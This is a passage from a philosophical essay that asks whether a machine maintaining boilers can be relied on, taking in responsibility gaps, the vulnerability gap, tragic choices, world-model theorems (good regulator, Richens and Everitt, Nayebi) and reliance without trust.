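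Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, compares machines to animals. He accepts that a machine can be a minimal agent, but argues that we already know how people can be responsible for minimal agents they use as instruments. He is responding to Sven Nyholm, who treats a person and the machine they supervise as collaborators. In Nyholm's example, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and can step in at any time, so the adult is responsible. Köhler agrees about the robbery, but denies that a supervised machine and its supervisor act together in the sense that two friends on a walk do and two strangers on the same pavement do not.

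Both accounts rely on supervision, which Nyholm explains as someone's power to stop the machine or take over. Nyholm also counts a company that monitors its vehicles and updates their software to match its own view of how they should drive. A supplier that did the same for its boiler machines would therefore qualify, even if a machine were alone in a basement at three in the morning.

The comparison with animals is more useful for deciding who must respond to a harm than for deciding who is to blame. If a dog that has always been gentle bites a child, the owner should apologise and help, and may have to pay, but few people would think she had done anything wrong.

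Daniel Tigard rejects premise 5. As Danaher reports his argument, either we can trace responsibility to a person, and there is no gap, or we can't, and the demand for someone to blame is a mistake. Tigard adds that we already have ways of dealing with harm by agents we can't blame, such as dogs, and that we can insist that machines do better in future. Peter Königs is also sceptical. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, place him among those who think existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty.

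Someone who believes in the responsibility gap has to explain how a death caused by the machine differs from a death caused by lightning. One obvious difference is that somebody put the machine in the basement and profits from it. But the more this matters, the more reason there is to hold that person responsible, and then there is no gap. A defender of the gap therefore has to find something else the family is owed that a blameless landlord may be unable to give.

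### Blame between people who can hurt each other

Vallor and Vierkant think the debate has concentrated too much on knowledge and control, because people often lack these too. Psychologists have found that biases, hunger and tiredness influence our decisions without our noticing, and that the reasons we give afterwards may be invented. Some of the evidence is shaky. They cite experiments in which flashing national flags too briefly for people to notice affected how those people voted, but they acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate.

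Vallor and Vierkant's argument does not depend on the flags. A clinician might look at a patient's symptoms, think of the wrong disease, and be unable to say why. She may not deserve blame, but she is clearly the person who has to answer to the patient. So a lack of insight into a decision does not by itself leave a gap in responsibility, although Vallor and Vierkant accept that machines make the problem worse.

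They then ask what blame is for. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible is closely tied to emotions such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. Later philosophers, including Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, argue that these reactions help make people responsible in the first place. On this account, responsibility is a skill that needs constant practice rather than a fixed trait. A patient's anger and a clinician's own shame may make the clinician more careful next time, even if she could not have done better this time. Blame can therefore be justified by how it shapes people, even when they lacked perfect knowledge or control.

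Answering for something can also involve more than giving reasons. If you borrow a friend's car, park it safely and see another driver scrape it, the damage isn't your fault, but you owe your friend an account of what happened and some help with the police report. After a more serious harm, the victim may want an apology, a remedy or a change in how things are done more than an explanation.

Vallor and Vierkant argue that all this depends on vulnerability. The patient depends on the clinician for their health, and the patient's reaction can hurt the clinician's reputation, confidence and livelihood. A machine feels no shame, so anger can't improve it. The people behind the machine can feel shame, but the way they work often shields them from that anger. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

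They illustrate it by changing the clinician's case. A patient uploads her test results, an automated system makes the wrong diagnosis, and she is permanently disabled. The only medical professional involved checks samples of the system's output and has never met her. He works on a team with engineers and data scientists. The patient doesn't know which of them should answer to her, and they may not know either.

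Now suppose that one medic invented the system, built it and is its only user. He understands the wrong diagnosis no better than the team did, but he is plainly the one who must answer to the patient. Only the number of people has changed, which suggests that the gap comes from dividing the work among so many. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than learning machines. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that bureaucracies and corporations have it too. They add that automation makes it worse by leaving people responsible for fragments of what used to be a single decision.

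Vallor and Vierkant's last example is an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Software has cancelled the flight and chosen the new one, and the agent can do little except point to an app. The passenger is furious but knows the agent has almost nothing to do with it. The agent faces the anger but can't respond by putting anything right, and they regard this as a moral injury to the agent as well.

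A supplier of boiler machines might therefore achieve very little by appointing someone to meet bereaved families. If she cannot change the machine or withdraw it, she is in the desk agent's position. The owner of a small heating firm who chose the machine, maintains it and can switch it off is more like the inventor. If so, much depends on how the supplier organises the work, and the family may have someone who answers to them even though a machine lit the burner.

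A weakness of the account is that if blame is justified because it improves people, an engineer can reply that she improves machines more reliably without it. Masley makes the same reply to the IBM slide. Vallor and Vierkant answer that moral exchanges between vulnerable people also sustain trust, solidarity and our understanding of ourselves, and would be worth keeping even if something else made us behave well. That is plausible, but they say little to defend it, and it gives the tenants no reason to expect fewer accidents. They also admit that they have diagnosed the problem but don't yet have a solution.

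### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that machines leave us with too many responsible people. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would still be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part, explains what he did to avoid accidents and assures them that he takes the death seriously.

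Kiener's general rule is that a person who causes a harm must answer for it if she had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, whether or not she was at fault. He supports the rule with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you can't take your children to the beach as you promised, your reason for taking them remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a driver who tried to avoid killing anyone but failed has a reason to do what he still can for the victim's parents.

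Kiener imagines an autonomous car whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was careless. On Kiener's rule both must answer for it, and so must the testers, regulators and consultants whose work contributed. He says that holding more people responsible need not make each of them less responsible.

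David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, does not accept the starting point. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which a blameless collision does not. Matthias could also grant all of Kiener's claims and still say that nobody deserves blame for the crash. Kiener has changed the question from who deserves blame to who should answer for the crash, though that may be the right question for a family that mainly wants an explanation and an apology.

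The harder objection is practical. The family of a poisoned tenant might face forty people who can each truthfully say they did their job properly. Kiener accepts that so much responsibility is hard to deal with. Vallor and Vierkant would add that a data scientist may not feel she owes anything to a patient she has never met, and they are unsure that she does. A firm could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance who will speak to the family and giving that person the power to act on what the family says.

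### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher no longer thinks we should try to close every gap. His 2022 argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and whoever chooses must sacrifice one of them. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had too few ventilators for the patients who needed them. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing was lost, by passing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt.

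Passing the decision to another person may only pass on the distress. Danaher gives the example of Facebook's content moderators, who look at horrifying material so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine, as far as anyone can tell, feels no distress, so giving it the decision could spare people that distress, but only if we don't then look for a human to carry the guilt. In these cases, he argues, we should accept that no one answers for the harm.

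Danaher accepts delegation only if the machine is reliable and takes the competing obligations into account, and only if people don't delegate so often that they lose the ability to make moral decisions. Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation removes no responsibility. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget chose that way of deciding and must answer for the result. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be entirely justified even when the outcome is terrible, and that we are often wrong to blame anyone for a tragic choice.

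Even if Danaher is right, his argument applies to only a small part of physical work. Deciding whether to turn off the heating in January, with a newborn upstairs and a flue that may be leaking, could be a tragic choice. A machine that didn't let the fan clear the combustion chamber would have faced no such choice, so its failure would not deserve the tolerance Danaher argues for. Firms would also be tempted to describe ordinary cost-cutting as a tragic choice and then blame the machine.

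### A proof that no one can be responsible

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that in some groups of people and machines no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. They set out four axioms:

- **Attributability.** An agent bears responsibility for an outcome only if its actions affected that outcome.
- **Foreseeability.** An agent's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability it could give the outcome, knowing what it knew and acting as it did.
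- **Non-vacuity.** At least one agent has more than a token share.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The proof applies to feedback loops, in which a machine's output affects a person and the person's response affects the machine. Each machine in the loop gets a score between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of hers. *L* is the lowest score in the loop, and *n* is the number of agents in it, counting both people and machines.

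Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no agent in the loop can predict certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − *L*. The foreseeability axiom therefore limits each agent's share of responsibility to 1 − *L*. Attributability excludes everyone outside the loop, because they had no effect on these outcomes, so the shares of the *n* agents in the loop add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three agents, the limit is about 0.67. If *L* is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

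Many physical jobs fall outside the theorem. A boiler machine that works alone, for example, isn't in a loop with anyone. If it consults a remote technician and adjusts to her replies, the two form a loop with a limit of 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, in which two AI models and a physician form a loop, scores 0.175, well below its limit of 0.67. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they note that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real workplaces.

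The foreseeability axiom fits physical work badly. Suppose the technician, with no machine involved, lights the burner too early, knowing that this carries a one in a thousand chance of an explosion, and the boiler explodes. The axiom limits her share of responsibility to one thousandth, which leaves nearly all of it unassigned. That can't be right, because she knowingly took the risk. Serious accidents at work are usually unlikely on any given day, so under the axiom almost everyone who causes one would bear very little responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable assignment always exists below their limit, but their proof assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is often false for rare accidents.

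Kiener would reject completeness as well. If Carol and Dan can each be fully responsible for the crash, their shares need not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that assigning responsibility to groups instead of individuals might avoid their result.

Their axioms also allow machines to hold shares of responsibility. Two of the three agents in the hospital loop are AI models, so an assignment could satisfy all four axioms and still give software most of the responsibility for a patient's death. Matthias and Sparrow would count that as a responsibility gap.

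## The view that reliable work requires understanding the process

Even if the landlord has found someone who will take responsibility for the machine, many people would still object that it doesn't understand combustion. They are predicting that a worker who doesn't know how a process behaves may do well for years while conditions stay the same, and then have a serious accident when something changes.

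"Understanding" can mean at least four things, and the technician has all of them:

- **Predicting.** She knows that a yellow flame usually goes with a high carbon monoxide reading.
- **Knowing what an intervention will do.** She knows that opening the air damper will bring the reading down.
- **Explaining.** She can say that carbon burns to carbon dioxide if it gets enough oxygen and forms carbon monoxide if it doesn't. She can also say what would probably have happened if she had left the damper alone.
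- **Skilled feel.** She hears that the burner is running rough before any instrument shows it, and may be unable to say what she heard.

Someone can predict well and still be wrong about the effects of intervening. A boiler's flame detector sends a signal when the burner is lit, so the signal is an excellent sign of a flame. But if a caretaker bridges the detector with a piece of wire, he produces the signal without lighting the burner. If he does this while the controller is trying to ignite the gas, the gas valve can stay open with nothing burning.

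The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught Haugeland, and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that people start out following rules but mostly stop as they become experts. Experts see what a situation calls for, and if pressed for their rules, they fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes this kind of skilled feel in pulp and paper mills that were moving their operators into computerised control rooms. One man judged the moisture in a roll of pulp by slapping it, and another judged paper by how his hair reacted to the static electricity around the machine. In the control room they had only numbers on a screen, and they had to learn to work out from those what the pulp was doing.

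These operators did the job well, but many of them could not have explained the process. That is a problem for the view that a reliable worker must be able to explain it. They did know what to do about wet pulp, so the view is easier to defend if it requires workers to know what their interventions do and treats explanation as a useful extra.

### When the causes change

In cold weather, boilers often lock out because their drain pipe has frozen. Suppose the machine has learned from thousands of these calls to thaw the pipe and reset the boiler after a frosty night, which nearly always works. This landlord then moves the pipe indoors, where it can't freeze. On the next frosty morning, the boiler locks out because ice has blocked the flue outlet. The machine still warms the pipe and resets the boiler, which may now send its fumes into the building. The technician, once she hears that the pipe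 was moved, looks for another cause.

Engineers call a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use a distribution shift. The argument from such shifts goes roughly like this:

1. The conditions of physical work change, sometimes in ways that the worker has never met.
2. A change breaks some of the regularities that the worker has learned and leaves others intact.
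3. A worker who knows only which things go together cannot tell which regularities will break.
4. A worker who knows what causes what can often tell.
5. So only a worker who knows the causes will stay reliable when conditions change.

The same argument applies to people. If Zuboff's mill had installed a device to remove static, the man who used his hair to judge whether paper was damp might have concluded that all of it was, unless he knew that his hair was responding to static.

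Premise 3 is the doubtful one. A machine that has visited enough buildings may already have encountered drains that someone had moved, or may have learned to use some other clue that works as well as causal knowledge. Whether such shortcuts can ever be enough is partly a mathematical question, which people have been trying to answer since 1970.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity where it should be. In their setup, the outcome depends on both the system's state and the regulator's response to it. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that a regulator can do this by always giving the same response to the same state, and they called this matching of responses to states a model.

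Conant and Ashby's proof establishes less than their title states. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it shows only that some good regulators are models. A regulator can also count as a model without containing any information about the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a regulator could satisfy the theorem by giving the same response to every state. For example, a drain in the boiler room floor is always open and keeps the floor dry, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it would be a model of whatever leaks onto the floor.

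Control engineers have a more rigorous result than Conant and Ashby's, called the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) discusses both results. Under the internal model principle, a controller can cancel a certain kind of disturbance perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, to hold the heating water at exactly 70 °C while the building steadily loses heat, a controller has to keep a running total of its past errors, which stands in for the steady loss. The principle holds fully only for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. The copy can also be tiny, and the running total of temperature errors contains nothing about carbon monoxide.

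Ruffini proposes a version that doesn't need linearity. He measures how well a system is regulated by how much the record of its output can be compressed. The temperature log of a well-regulated boiler is nearly the same number over and over, so a computer can store it in fewer bits than the log of an unregulated one. For each bit by which the information shared between the regulator and the system falls short of the bits saved, the upper limit on the probability of that pairing roughly halves. A regulator that saves many bits therefore probably shares a lot of information with the system. But sharing information with a system is a weak sense of having a model of it, and all the shared information could be about water temperature.

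### Coping with change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) addresses the argument about changing causes with a proof about an agent that sees part of its surroundings, makes one decision and gets a better or worse result. Someone then changes the surroundings and tells the agent what has changed, but gives it no chance to practise. The proof shows that if the agent still decides well after a large enough range of changes, it must have learned a causal model, meaning information about what causes what and how strongly.

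Supporters of this view give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She cannot experiment on the patients by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To judge their risks correctly, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that judged the risks equally well would need the same knowledge.

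The proof shows how to extract the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a machine only diagnoses boilers, and its readings fit either a covered air vent or a faulty gas valve. An investigator tells it that vandals have covered the vents in a certain share of buildings, and raises that share until the diagnosis switches from the valve to the vent. The share at which it switches depends on how likely a covered vent is to produce those readings. The investigator can repeat this with other changes and mixtures of changes to work out which factors affect which, including factors the machine never observes directly.

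If the agent always makes the best possible decisions, this recovers the whole causal structure behind the results it aims for in almost every task. If its decisions are slightly worse, this recovers an approximation that may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find good decisions after any such change. They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means a learned causal model.

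This is close to what the defender of the technician wanted, but the proof assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every factor in its surroundings. No technician can do that, and a machine that coped with the dozen changes usual in boiler rooms might have only a patchy model. Richens and Everitt expect that such a machine would still have some causal knowledge. Their proof also covers only decisions that don't alter the surroundings, so it applies to diagnosing the boiler but not to relighting it. They think it can be extended, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proof.

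Another assumption is that the best decision depends on the conditions. This isn't true of the boiler's controller when the flame goes out. It shuts the gas valve, which is right whether the cause is wind, dirt or a failed pump. The controller needs no causal model because its designers found one response that is safe for every cause. Engineers deliberately design machines this way, and it is often the cheapest way to make them reliable. But a single response doesn't work for relighting the burner, because the right way to do that depends on why the flame went out.

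The theorem also gives no reason to think that machines lack understanding. It applies to any agent, so a machine that adapted as well as the technician would have to contain a causal model too. Some evidence suggests that trained systems can acquire something like one. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

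### Carrying out long tasks

Richens and colleagues (2025) asked a related question about agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. A goal is a sequence of stages, and its depth, *n*, is the number of stages. Some goals let the agent choose between sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate, *d*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If *d* is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to a given depth is at least 90 per cent of the best possible agent's chance.

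They prove that anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can work out a world model from its choices. A world model is information for predicting the effects of actions, in this case the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given outcome.

Suppose an old burner sometimes fails to light, and an investigator wants to know what a machine's behaviour implies about how often this happens. She gives the machine a goal with two branches, and it must choose one at the start. In either branch, it tries to light the burner 100 times. It succeeds in the first branch if the burner fails at most *r* times, and in the second if the burner fails more than *r* times. A capable machine picks the second branch when *r* is 0 and the first when *r* is 100. If it switches at about 30, its behaviour implies that the burner fails about 30 per cent of the time. A machine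 that often chose the wrong branch would often fail at the goal, so a low rate of failure at the goal guarantees that the estimate is roughly right.

If *P* is the true probability of the outcome, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bottom of the fraction is 100 × 0.9 = 90. For an outcome that happens half the time, the top is 0.5 and the error is at most about 0.07. The machine's choices therefore give a useful estimate of the probability, between roughly 0.43 and 0.57.

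For an outcome that happens once in a hundred attempts, the numerator is 0.0198 and the error is at most about 0.015. That limit is larger than the probability itself, 0.01, so a machine could meet the required standard on every goal and still behave as though the outcome never happened. If the outcome is an explosion, one would especially want the machine to have learned that it can happen.

The guarantee weakens further for rarer events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the permitted error is almost five times that probability. The permitted error falls below the probability only if the machine can succeed at goals with more than about 220 stages for a one-in-a-hundred event, or more than about 2,200 for a one-in-a-thousand event. A visit to a boiler has perhaps a dozen stages. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not need to learn low-probability outcomes.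 It might still have learned them, because their method recovers only what the agent's choices reveal.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on random experience of varying length. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In a world this small, the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal seems stricter than necessary.

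### What the proof leaves out

An agent with only immediate goals needs no world model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent, which always makes the best choice for the next step but whose choices give no information about the probabilities. So the theorem does not apply to a machine that only reacts to the current reading, however reliable it is.

The proof also makes the standard assumption that every state can be reached from every other. This excludes the harms that make physical work consequential, because no sequence of actions leads from a wrecked boiler room or a dead tenant back to the earlier situation. The investigator's method requires the machine to return to the same situation and try the same action a hundred times, which is impossible after an explosion. The theorem therefore does not show that a capable machine has learned about irreversible harm, even when the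 harm is not especially rare.

The agent's surroundings must also behave the same way throughout, but flues corrode and seals wear out. The agent must also see the complete state of its surroundings, and a worker with one gas meter cannot see all of that.

Even within its assumptions, the theorem is about information, not comprehension. Someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, but the table comprehends nothing about the moon. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses its world model to plan or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. The agent could therefore have what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called competence without comprehension. The theorem also cannot show that a machine understands boilers the way the technician does when she explains one.

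Success at many goals also does not guarantee the causal knowledge that Richens and Everitt describe. Soot on a burner and a shortage of air often occur together, and each can cause the other. A machine might achieve every goal in the existing boiler room without its behaviour showing which causes which. The direction of causation would matter only after someone changed the boiler, for example by fitting a burner that cannot collect soot. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. A supplier who demonstrates that its machine can carry out any instruction in a test building has therefore not shown that the machine will cope in a different one.

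### The extensions of 2026

Several papers in 2026 relaxed these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that sometimes choose at random and to surroundings they see only in part. Random choice weakens the guarantee. With the same failure rate and depth as before, the permitted error for a one-in-a-hundred event rises from 0.015 to about 0.05. Cifuentes also showed that the proof works with much simpler goals that have only two branches each. He still assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

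His result for partly hidden surroundings is odd, as he says, because it holds even when the agent can't see anything. It does so because he defines the goals by what really happens, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to learn about the hidden facts. In the carbon monoxide case, a supplier that scores its machine on whether the air in the flats is safe pushes it to learn how the gas spreads. If the score depends only on the meter in the boiler room, the machine can score perfectly while its behaviour contains no information about the second floor.

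Hidden facts also make memory important. Suppose the panel shows the same lockout light after one failed attempt to light the burner as it does after six, when there may be much more gas in the chamber. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent must remember such differences to do well on average. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite choices, an agent that confuses them will get at least one wrong. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes up a similar problem for an agent that must work in many environments and isn't told which one it is in. Such an agent has to remember whatever it learns about its current environment. Richens and Everitt's doctor had an easier task, because somebody told her about the treatment.

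Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average, which is more realistic than assuming that it does well at every goal. But his conclusion is then also about averages, and the average error can be low even if the error about the one fatal outcome is large. He also shows that one can infer from the agent's choices what an intervention will do, but generally not what would have happened otherwise. A machine might therefore contain everything needed to relight the boiler safely, and an investigator might still be unable to learn from it whether waiting another minute would have prevented the explosion.

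Another of Nayebi's results concerns how to test a machine's judgement of danger. Suppose it has to bet on whether the boiler will explode, and it always bets correctly that an explosion is less likely than not. It would bet the same way whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten. Learning what its behaviour implies about the size of the risk requires a series of comparisons, such as whether it would rather bet on an explosion or on a lottery that wins one time in a thousand. Nayebi concludes more generally that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between things its tasks never test.

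Richens and colleagues observed that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate world model if it can keep to that rate on long enough goals. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't hold to any fixed failure rate below 100 per cent as goals grow without limit. Small shortfalls can build up, so a machine that achieved 99 per cent of the best possible chance of success at each stage would be down to about 37 per cent after 100 stages and below 1 per cent after 500. The paper proposes certifying a machine's knowledge of particular outcomes by testing it on a small set of chosen goals. For the boiler machine, a certificate covering ignition and ventilation would be more informative than a general claim that it understands boilers.

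### Working without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought much of this effort was unnecessary. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again doesn't need to store a description of the room, which would soon be out of date anyway. He built robots out of layers of simple reactions, such as turning away from an obstacle or heading for open space, with no central map or plan. Richens and colleagues treat him as their main opponent. They accept that machines built without an explicit world model have since learned a wide range of tasks, but reply that these machines may have learned world models implicitly.

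Brooks's early robots don't contradict the theorem, because they were not general in the sense it requires. They could wander around without hitting the furniture, but they couldn't carry out an arbitrary sequence of instructions. Brooks may be right about narrow work, so the dispute is about how narrow a boiler technician's work is.

A household thermostat, an even simpler example, turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It contains no information about walls, weather or radiators, but it still works when someone opens a window because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it instead of predicting it.

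This works for a thermostat because it can measure what matters, it gets the measurement quickly, and a small error does no harm before the next correction. But a worker lighting a burner can't find out whether the chamber is full of gas by lighting it and correcting the mistake. She can test the air first, which is a form of Brooks's advice, but only if she knows to test for gas. When a harm is irreversible, somebody has to know in advance what to check.

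The machine itself need not understand the process if somebody else does, as cement kilns show. A cement kiln is a long steel tube that turns slowly while limestone and clay bake inside it at about 1,450 °C. The chemistry is hard to describe in equations, and for decades skilled operators ran kilns largely by experience. Around 1980 the Danish firm F. L. Smidth began automating them with fuzzy logic, a method of calculating with vague terms such as "rather hot". Its engineers copied the operators' own rules of thumb, such as cutting the fuel a little when the kiln was too hot and short of oxygen. The firm went on to sell the controllers to cement makers in many countries.

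The controller contained no theory of cement, so the kiln is a good counterexample to the claim that reliable work requires an explanation of the process. It is a weaker counterexample to the claim that reliable work requires knowledge of interventions, because the controller's rules came from operators who had learned over years what happens when they cut the fuel. The controller relied on this earlier understanding, and it worked as long as conditions stayed within the operators' experience.

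Dreyfus would have expected copied rules to fall short of the experts who supplied them, since experts can't state most of what they know. But the rules were good enough for the routine running of a kiln. Kilns also respond slowly, and a small mistake usually just wastes fuel or produces a poor batch. Operators remained in the control room and could take over when something unusual happened. A machine running a boiler alone in a basement would have to control a faster process, with no operator there to take over.

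Dreyfus's account of expertise may even support the case for the machine. If experts rely on a feel acquired through practice and not on a theory, a machine might acquire something similar from a great deal of practice, without anyone writing rules for it. Dreyfus thought that expertise also required a body and a human way of life. But if the machine adapts to changed conditions as well as the expert does, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that both have learned a causal model, even if neither can explain it.

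### Whether everything has a model

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. These agents seem to contradict Conant and Ashby's theorem, and Virgo and colleagues account for them with a different one. They call something a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it keeps conditions within an acceptable range indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating them from what it senses, and acting on them.

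In the proof, the observer lists, for each internal state of the regulator, the surroundings in which a regulator in that state would go on succeeding, and counts that list as what the regulator believes. When a thermostat's switch is on, for example, the list contains rooms that more heat won't make too hot. Because the thermostat keeps succeeding, the list for its next state always includes the room as it is then. The list therefore changes as a rational person's beliefs would, apart from some forgetting.

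The theorem covers every good regulator because its requirements are so weak. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its list of suitable surroundings never changes and it "believes" the same thing for as long as it holds the door. They don't recommend taking this belief seriously. The model also depends partly on the observer, who has to decide what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and which conditions are acceptable. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme. His internal state changes with nearly everything he learns, so an observer who attributes beliefs to him is describing something real about how he solves the case.

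Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who wants to build a regulator should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues don't think this follows from their own theorem, since the task may require only a trivial model. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for very different things, including video generators, simulators and sometimes any policy for choosing actions. He points out that a useful model needs to reproduce only the properties that matter for its purpose. A weather forecaster's model, for instance, leaves out most of what happens in the air.

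The landlord would do better to ask what the boiler machine's internal state responds to than whether the machine has a model, because on one definition even a doorstop has a model. If the machine's internal state is the same whether the air vent is open or covered by a child's drawing, its model leaves out the vent, however much it contains about the rest of the boiler.

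## The view that a tested record is enough

Other people would say the landlord can rely on the boiler machine without looking inside it, as long as he has good evidence that it seldom causes harm and there are people who will answer for it when it does. His tenants already rely, without thinking about it, on a lift with no attendant and on the hot water system's relief valve, in which a spring holds a disc shut until the pressure gets too high. Neither device cares about anyone or understands physics.

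Defenders can add that he judges technicians in much the same way. He can't observe how much a technician cares or how well she understands combustion, so he checks her licence and asks her previous customers. That record is usually much smaller than the one the maker of ten thousand machines could offer.

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett says such devices have "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he credits the idea to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Darwin explained how natural selection, which understands nothing, could produce wings and eyes. Turing showed in 1936 that a machine could do any calculation a person can do by rule, in steps so simple that the machine doesn't need to understand what a number is.

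Dennett describes a termite mound that looks remarkably like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and reasons for them, while the termites built their mound with neither, and with no termite in charge. Dennett also describes how attendants used to run lifts by following rules, and how engineers later built similar rules into the controls, so that the lift did the attendant's job without the attendant's understanding.

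Dennett thinks comprehension is made up of competences and comes in degrees. On this view, a machine that could do everything the technician can do with a boiler, including explaining it and coping with odd faults, would understand it as well as she does. This helps those who think a tested record is enough, but it also means that a machine that can do only some of these things has only some of her understanding. A record of routine visits tests whether the machine can do routine work, but not whether it can explain the boiler or cope with odd faults.

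The lift's engineers understood what it had to do, but nobody understood the termites' mound. Termites build well because natural selection eliminated the colonies that built badly. A machine that learns from examples is somewhat closer to the termites, and competence of that kind can fail abruptly when the surroundings change. For example, newly hatched sea turtles find the sea at night by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. This worked until people put lights along the beaches, and many hatchlings now crawl inland and die.

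Dennett himself worried less about machines taking over than about people overestimating what their tools understand and giving them authority beyond their competence.

### Reliance without trust

Several writers accept that machines can't be trusted but see no reason to stop using them. In her 2018 essay *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust is a relation between peers who can hold each other to account, and that people and software are not peers in this sense. She thinks we should instead require the companies that build and run software to show that they took proper care.

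The philosopher Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion in *In AI We Trust* (2020) after examining three accounts of trust. The first requires the other party to have certain feelings towards us, such as the goodwill in Baier's account, and a machine has none. The second requires a duty that we can hold the other party responsible for neglecting, and we can't hold a machine responsible. The third requires only a rational prediction, based on past performance, that the other party will do the job. A machine can meet that condition, but Ryan says that this is only reliance. He objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which a European Commission expert group had adopted, partly because it draws attention away from the people who should be held responsible for the machine.

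The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen rejects this distinction. He thinks that trusting something means no longer questioning it, so a climber can trust her rope and feel betrayed when it snaps. If he is right, the tenants may already trust their boiler. That would change the terminology more than the practical advice, but it does point to the danger that people who have relied on something for years tend to stop inspecting it. A relief valve is safe to rely on partly because somebody inspects it, so anyone who recommends reliance also has to assign someone to keep checking.

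### How engineers justify reliance

Engineers rarely defend a safety device by its record alone. They begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the plant could hurt someone. In one common method, developed at the British chemical firm ICI in the 1960s, a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. For a boiler, "no air flow" leads to carbon monoxide and "gas flow before ignition" leads to an explosion.

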